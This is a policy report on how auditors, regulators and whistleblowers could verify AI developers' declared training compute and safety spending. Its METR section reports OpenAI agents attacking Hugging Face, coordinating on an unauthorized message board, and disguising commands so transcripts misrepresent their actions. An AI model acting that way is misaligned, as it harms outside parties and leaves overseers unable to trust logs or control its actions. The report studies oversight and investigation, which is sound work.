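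Critics can also question the institute's neutrality. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because businesses that use those models can add their own safeguards.

An auditor with internal access could settle some questions the reviewers had to leave open. The index states that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives. If such a body exists, an auditor could read its mandate and check whether it has ever stopped a release. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but from outside they could not tell whether the company lacked one or revealed very little about it. An auditor with the payroll and scheduler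 logs could tell. An auditor could also check whether a company's published safety research has influenced the models it sells.

### No pass mark for the 18 percent

Nobody has fixed a standard for safety spending, so a performance auditor who examined the developer's claim could not simply declare it correct or incorrect. The EU's auditors give that kind of verdict in a different audit, in which they estimate each year what share of EU spending broke the rules and compare it with a fixed threshold of 2 percent. The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* reports that the estimate for 2025 was 3.8 percent, so the auditors issued an adverse opinion.

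Their climate report had no such threshold. It gave reasons for preferring 13 percent to 20, and the Commission could disagree with them without disputing any payment. Similarly, one performance auditor might conclude that 16 percent is a fairer figure than 18 for the invented developer, while another, using equally defensible coefficients, might arrive at 11 or 20. A regulator or investor who has to know whether the 18 percent is correct would instead need an opinion based on agreed criteria.

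## How would deliberate misreporting be found?

Tips expose more known frauds than any other method, and they may also be the likeliest way to find deliberate misreporting by an AI developer. Routine audits seldom find fraud, largely because of how auditors work.

Auditors test samples, and they usually announce what they will examine so that the developer can have the records and staff ready. This works well against honest mistakes, which are as likely to be in the sample as anywhere else. Suppose a developer has ten data centers of similar size and the auditor will visit four. An accidental omission has a 40 percent chance of being at one of those four. But a developer that knows which four and wants to hide a training run will use one of the other six. If the auditor chose the sites at random and kept the choice secret, the chance of visiting the site with the hidden run would rise from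 zero to 40 percent.

Auditors also rely on what managers tell them. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must ask the developer to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows about. An honest manager may remember a missing item when asked to sign, but a manager who has hidden a training run will sign anyway, and the signed confirmation is then useful only later, as evidence that the manager lied.

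### How known frauds came to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. External audits exposed at most 3 percent. Employees provided 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent.

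These figures cover only discovered frauds, and undiscovered ones may differ. They also leave out frauds that external auditors deterred. The closest category to a false declaration is financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates a company's accounts. It occurred in 6 percent of the cases but lasted a median of 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases.

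The ACFE studies frauds against employers, such as theft and bribery. Understating compute instead benefits the developer, and may also benefit employees who own its shares. The manager who would normally receive a tip may have ordered the fraud. Tips about false declarations could therefore be rarer than the ACFE's figures suggest, at least inside the company.

### Investigating a compute total

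Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that the invented developer trained a model through a subsidiary's cloud account to avoid declaring the run. An investigator would proceed roughly as follows.

1. **Assess the trigger.** A claim that the developer "is hiding compute" would give the investigator nowhere to start. This engineer names the subsidiary and says the run used 10,000 chips for 29 days. At the developer's usual utilisation, that is just over 10^25 FLOP, enough to put a model above the EU threshold. The investigator asks how the engineer knows, because someone who worked on the run is a better witness than someone who heard about it from a colleague.

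2. **Preserve the records.** In the ACFE's cases, 28 percent of frauds involved altered electronic files and 17 percent involved deleted or withheld ones. Many systems also delete old logs automatically. The investigator asks the cloud provider to keep the subsidiary's logs, ideally before the developer learns of the inquiry, and tells the developer to stop deleting its own. The investigator then works from copies and records a hash of each original, so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed.

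3. **Compare data sets.** The developer's reconciliation would still balance, because its bills for 100 million chip-hours don't include the subsidiary's account. The investigator compares the provider's usage log with payments between the two companies and with the names of people who logged in to the account. If the developer paid the subsidiary about $14 million that month, the price of 7 million chip-hours, and its own engineers logged in every day, the run was probably the developer's. The training log matters too. If utilisation was 35 percent instead of 40, the run used 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and was below the threshold.

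4. **Interview staff.** It makes sense to start with the engineers who scheduled the run and speak to the managers who approved it later. The investigator interviews them separately and asks for their accounts before showing them documents, so that they cannot adjust their answers to fit.

5. **Establish intent.** The staff who calculated the total may not have known about the subsidiary. The developer's lawyers may have concluded in good faith that it counted as a separate company. Or an executive may have moved the run because of the threshold. To prove the last explanation, the investigator might need a message explaining why the executive moved the run, and proof that whoever signed the declaration had already read it.

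6. **Refer the case.** If the developer appears to have broken the law, the investigator sends the evidence to an authority that can impose penalties. A private investigator hired by the developer's board may have no duty to do this. Only 54 percent of the ACFE's cases went to law enforcement, and fear of bad publicity was one reason that organizations gave for not referring the others.

### Investigating a safety figure

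An investigator can follow the same steps when a developer is suspected of inflating its safety share, but the most useful records are different. In the earlier example, an auditor found that the invented developer had relabelled three projects, worth $14 million, as safety in the last week of the year. Without the relabelling, its safety spending would have been $166 million, or 16.6 percent of the research budget instead of 18 percent.

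The accounting system's change history should show who changed the labels, and the original proposals should show what the projects were for. The changes could be innocent, since finance staff often correct mistakes at the end of the year, though they would normally move some projects out of the safety category as well as into it. If each correction was equally likely to go either way, all three would favor the developer one time in eight, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. An email telling staff to "get us to 18 percent" would be much stronger evidence.

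| Suspicion | Records of what happened | Records of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Understated compute total | Cloud providers' logs for every affiliate, payments between companies, login records, training logs | Instructions to move or rename a run, drafts of the declaration, legal advice if the developer agrees to release it |
| Inflated safety share | Change history of accounting labels, project proposals, time records, scheduler logs | Requests to reach a particular percentage, earlier drafts with a lower share, objections from staff |

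### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outsiders have investigated a serious problem inside a leading developer, although they examined an incident and not a declaration. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let a team of three from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, work at its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

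OpenAI gave the METR team about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. METR accepted no payment, but for the analysis it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

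The team checked its transcripts for completeness much as a compute auditor would check records. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The check was important because OpenAI had selected the transcripts. OpenAI supplied only about 285 for the first two visits, and provided the larger set after METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete.

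METR described the limits of its work in detail. It had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where noted, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

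The three investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes and sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably. Some of the transcripts were unreliable too, because agents had disguised one command as another in roughly 7 percent of them. METR found only small tests of this technique but could not rule out more serious tampering. If a developer lets AI agents manage its job scheduler, the scheduler's records could be unreliable in the same way, which is another reason for a compute investigator to get logs from the cloud provider.

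Some LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the team's small size and narrow scope. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR back. METR acknowledges some of this pressure. It writes in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

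These terms were reasonable for a first voluntary investigation, and METR learned far more than it could have from outside. The same terms would be too weak for investigating a suspected false declaration, because a developer suspected of lying should not be able to choose the questions, dates and evidence.

### Whistleblowers and bounties

Insiders can often explain things that logs don't record, such as why a manager moved a training run. They can also reveal a company's broken promises. For example, sources told a journalist that OpenAI's alignment team never received the compute it was promised in 2023.

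California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. An accountant who notices relabelled projects, or a technician who finds an unlisted cluster, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal conduct. That law may not help someone who reports a safety percentage that is misleading but legal. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

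Some proposals also include bounties for people who disclose unaccounted compute. The SEC already pays similar bounties for information about violations of US securities law. When a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay them 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. At those rates, a whistleblower whose tip led to a $50 million fine would receive $5 million to $15 million, which might make up for a lost career and lost shares. But bounties could attract false reports or encourage employees to wait while a small omission grows into a large one. A regulator could reduce false reports by paying only for details that an investigator can confirm, such as a data center's location or a cloud account number.

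### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the rules for talking to outside investigators can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

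OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. It told the Journal it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

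The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

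The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce outside oversight, but OpenAI has not ended that work. The Journal reported that OpenAI had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems, though METR said the company redacted some of the findings. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model designs.

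No independent party appears to have examined the evidence behind either account of the dismissals. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would make later investigations harder whichever account is right. He wants developers to set clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. An audit contract could include such rules and specify an approved channel that records every message. Disappearing messages reduce the risk of leaks, but they can leave an innocent employee without proof of what was said.

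### Powers to compel evidence

Government investigators can subpoena a developer that refuses to cooperate, though subpoenas don't always produce evidence quickly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI at the end of September, as part of an investigation described in California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so.

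The lawsuit also matters for declarations because it treats public safety assurances as possible deception. California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. A state could plausibly make a similar claim about an inflated safety figure. The penalty might be small, since California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted one published percentage as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $5,000. California is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

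The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which began an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, can demand documents and testimony when it suspects a company of deceptive practices. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. With a similar order, the FTC could require every large developer to explain its compute records without waiting for a tip.

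Companies that sell shares to the public also risk lawsuits from investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue the company if the statement was materially false, without proving intent to deceive. This covers the compute expenses in Anthropic's prospectus. For claims made elsewhere, such as Anthropic's blog post about safety's 6 percent share of research compute, investors would generally have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investors might not care about a hidden training run that cost $14 million, but they might care a great deal if hiding it exposed the company to a large fine.

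### The costs of investigating

Investigations can take a long time. Four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit, long enough for a developer to train and release another model, and Bonta's office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions. Investigations also make people less cooperative. Once a developer expects a penalty, its lawyers will check every document before releasing it, and employees may say as little as possible. Managers may start putting less in writing, which would make the next routine audit harder.

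Regulators can reduce these costs by investigating only specific, credible suspicions, but they would then miss misreporting that nobody has noticed. To help find it, auditors could log every discrepancy they cannot explain, such as the invented developer's 5 million missing chip-hours, so that a later investigator could look for patterns. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal, in which developers would systematically log misbehavior by their AI agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

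A regulator could also choose some developers for investigation at random. If it investigated two out of ten each year, a developer that committed fraud for two years would have a 36 percent chance of being investigated during that time. The threat alone might deter some developers. In the ACFE's data, organizations that used surprise audits had median fraud losses 50 percent lower than those that did not, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. However, those organizations may also be better run in other ways.

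## Who could carry out these audits, and what does the law require?

No law in force appears to require an independent auditor to confirm a developer's compute total or its safety spending. The European Commission can demand the evidence behind a compute total. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but those will examine how developers manage catastrophic risks. For now, a developer that wants either figure audited would have to hire an auditor itself.

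| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Closest audit design | Compute total | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Investigation, or a compliance audit by the regulator | Covered | No figure required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Compliance audit with recommendations | Only if the developer's safety framework depends on it | Only if the framework promises it |
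| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria for approving auditors due by January 2028 | None required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from January 2029 | Sets rules for compliance audits but requires none | Possibly covered | Probably not covered |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Compliance audit of internal controls | Not among the reported commitments | Not among the reported commitments |
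| Federal FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | Compliance audit, plus a performance audit for the largest developers | Decides who is covered | Part of a wider spending figure that decides who is covered |

### The European Commission

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to hand over any information needed to check compliance, including its technical documentation, which must state the compute used for training. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

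Suppose the invented developer notified the Commission of 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP and left out the 0.8 × 10^25 it used to generate synthetic data. The Commission could demand a list of the synthetic data and the jobs that produced it. A private auditor could ask for the same list, but a developer that refused would risk only a bad report. Both articles apply to the developer and don't mention searching data centers or getting logs from cloud providers, so the Commission would struggle to find a run that the developer had kept out of its own records.

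The closest commitment on safety spending is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate resources, including money, staff and compute. The code sets no minimum, so a regulator could check whether a safety team had enough chips to do its job, as a performance auditor would, but not whether a developer had reached a required percentage.

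### Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini reads the law the same way. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit of compliance with all the Act's obligations. The narrower reading seems more likely because it follows the wording DLA Piper quotes.

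On either reading, the auditor's report has to describe the developer's compliance, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. Compute totals and safety spending are not on that list, but a developer can bring them into the audit by including them in its own framework. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, called for new risk assessments after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts gains from better training methods. An auditor checking such a promise would need to know how much compute each model had used. If a developer promised in its framework to spend a certain share of compute on safety testing, the auditor would have to check that share.

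The auditor decides whether the developer "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This standard resembles materiality, but no auditor has yet had to decide how large a breach it allows.

The state will see less than the auditor. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The developer then removes trade secrets and other sensitive information from the report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no provision giving the state an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep a copy. If an auditor found that compute logs were unreliable, the developer might argue that the details were a trade secret.

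The law also appears to have the same gap as the laws in California and New York. A developer that wrongly puts its model below the compute threshold will not hire an auditor, so nobody will check the compute count that exempted it.

### California

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires any company to hire one. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that developers do not have to use these organizations. Developers may still have a reason to use them, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm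 caused by an AI system can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's system for counting training compute could arguably qualify, because the developer needs the count to know whether SB 53 applies. An audit of the developer's safety-spending share probably would not, since no state law requires that figure.

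Some of the reporting rules would suit a compute audit well. An auditor must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. A compute auditor who never saw a subsidiary's cloud account would have to disclose that. Auditors may not evaluate systems they helped build. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

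Licensed accounting firms that follow the AICPA's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence. They also satisfy its rules on the contents of reports if they cover the required subject matter. For competence in machine learning, California therefore relies mainly on the accounting profession's general rule that accountants take on only work they are competent to do.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

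On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. An auditor hired under the accord could examine how a company records its compute, but the company could also choose a scope that leaves this out.

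The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would create two legal duties. It would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. This compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the Commerce Department would also receive an unredacted copy of the report.

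The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether they reduce catastrophic risks enough. The bill defines "enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This assessment is much closer to a performance audit, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings.

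The bill would use both compute and spending to decide which developers are covered, but would not require an audit of either. To be covered, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. To count as large, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. For the top category, those amounts rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development costs. Development costs include training, security and evaluation, so the total does not show safety spending separately. The invented developer's research budget of $1,000 million a year would easily meet the $1 billion test. But the bill counts the original training run and later modifications, and does not mention experiments or discarded runs. Counted that way, the developer's 4.15 × 10^25 FLOP is below the compute threshold, so it would not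 have to be audited.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by then. The proposal could survive that change, since the bill's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat.

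Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the federal bill's rules would replace the state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audits might then never begin, but the federal audits would start within about a year of the bill becoming law.

### Which auditors have the skills and access?

| Auditor | Accounting skill | Machine-learning skill | Access to a private developer | Capacity |
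|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | High | Needs engineers or outside experts | By contract | Large |
| AI evaluation group, such as METR | Low | High | By invitation or contract | Small |
| Developer's internal audit team | High if it hires trained auditors | Can borrow the company's engineers | Continuous, if the board insists on it | Set by the company |
| Regulator | Varies | Has to compete with developers for staff | By law, within its powers | Often small at first |
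| National audit office | High | Usually limited | Rare without a new law | Large, but shared across government |

No single candidate has everything the work requires. An accounting firm can confirm invoices, test payments and write an opinion under established standards, but it may not notice that a utilisation figure refers to the wrong number format. An evaluation group is more likely to catch that mistake but has little experience of confirming bills with suppliers. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the bill, was confident that boutique firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. A joint team of accountants and engineers seems more realistic for auditing a compute total.

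Accounting firms can also have commercial ties to developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A firm that profits from selling a developer's product has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it owns no shares in that company.

*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in other high-risk industries. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could do serious harm. Private auditors under public supervision could handle audits of governance and security, which other industries already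 do well. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees for this work.

Audits of compute and safety spending mostly involve records and controls, so under this division they belong with private auditors. But scheduler logs can reveal what a developer plans to build next. A regulator might reasonably have its own staff check the most sensitive logs and let an accounting firm check everything else.

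An internal audit team would see the records as they are created. Schuett (2025), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should have a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. The team would test whether the company's risk management works and could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett warns that senior managers can still capture such a team.

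At the hypothetical developer, internal auditors could reconcile chip-hours every week and ask about missing hours while the engineers still remembered what happened. An outside auditor who arrived a year later might never explain the 5 million missing hours. But the internal auditors would be the developer's employees, so regulators and investors would want an outsider to repeat some of their checks.

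National audit offices are well suited to auditing the regulators. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on whether the licensed verifiers have enough capacity and are independent of the industry, but it would not give the GAO access to developers' logs. The European Court of Auditors could examine how well the Commission checks the compute figures it receives.

### Why it matters who pays the auditor

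Most of these laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who reports an unwelcome result may lose the client, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars any other financial interest between the two and any fee that depends on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But a developer could still replace a strict auditor the next year.

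The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, they made several changes:

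- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more when their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked in both groups during the same period and reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that the old system's main problem was the auditors' incentives rather than their ability to measure accurately. Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution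 by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. AI audits also differ from pollution audits in ways that could make the reforms work less well. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few teams could audit a frontier developer's compute. Gujarat's engineers could return to a plant and take another reading within days, whereas anyone rechecking a training run has to rely mostly on the same logs as the first auditor.

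Still, the central idea should transfer well to compute totals. Under a precise counting rule, two competent auditors with the same records should get nearly the same figure, so a recheck would expose a careless or lenient auditor. It would work poorly for the safety share until auditors agreed on how to classify mixed projects, because two honest auditors could report very different figures.

The audits would be easy to fund. The FRONTIER Act's top category would include roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and a moderate-assurance engagement in the AI Assurance Levels costs roughly $1 million. If a regulator also rechecked one of the five audits at random each year, the annual total would be about $6 million, or $1.2 million per developer. An auditor who was lenient every year would then have a 49 percent chance of being rechecked within three years.

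The FRONTIER Act includes the power to recheck but lets the developer choose and pay its verifier. With only about five customers in the top category, a verifier with two of them would lose half its business there if one left. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, expects competition to improve their methods and points out that the government could revoke a license when a verifier's work fails. The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, because they could lose their license for missing a serious weakness. But a weakness might only be discovered after an accident, while a developer can replace its verifier at any time. Assigning verifiers at random would keep the benefits of licensing without letting developers choose the most lenient one.

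Developers who pay their own auditors don't always get the findings they want, as the first Digital Services Act audits showed. Paying auditors from a central fund would protect those who are already willing to report bad news and put more pressure on the others to report it.

### Evaluators who work inside developers

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. So far these arrangements include METR's employee-like access at Anthropic and a pilot at OpenAI. They could give outsiders better day-to-day access than most audit contracts would.

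In both cases the evaluators mainly study safety, but their access could help with an audit of either figure. With the scheduler's records, METR staff could check Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for one week of July and see whether the share was similar in other weeks. But if Anthropic's exclusion for model designs covers parameter counts, the evaluators could not calculate a model's compute from its size and training tokens. They would have to rely on chip-hours and utilisation, without that calculation as a check on either.

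METR relies on donations and took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI. This reduces one conflict of interest, because a developer cannot threaten to withhold its fee. But many of METR's donors are worried about the risks of AI, so a developer that received a critical report might question its neutrality. Relying on donations also limits how many people METR can hire, and one small nonprofit would struggle to place experienced staff at every large developer.

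Publication is a bigger problem. One critic of METR's Hugging Face investigation pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite METR back.

Companies reply that they have to protect trade secrets and security details, and lawmakers have largely accepted this. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both allow redactions to protect them. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal legislation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

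The companies' concerns justify hiding a model's design or a security flaw, but rarely whether a declared total is right. An auditor could publish a sentence such as "the declared compute total is within 5 percent of the figure we calculated" without revealing how the developer trained its model. The contract could protect that sentence from redaction, require that a regulator receive the full report, and bar the developer from ending the auditor's access before the auditor has published its findings.
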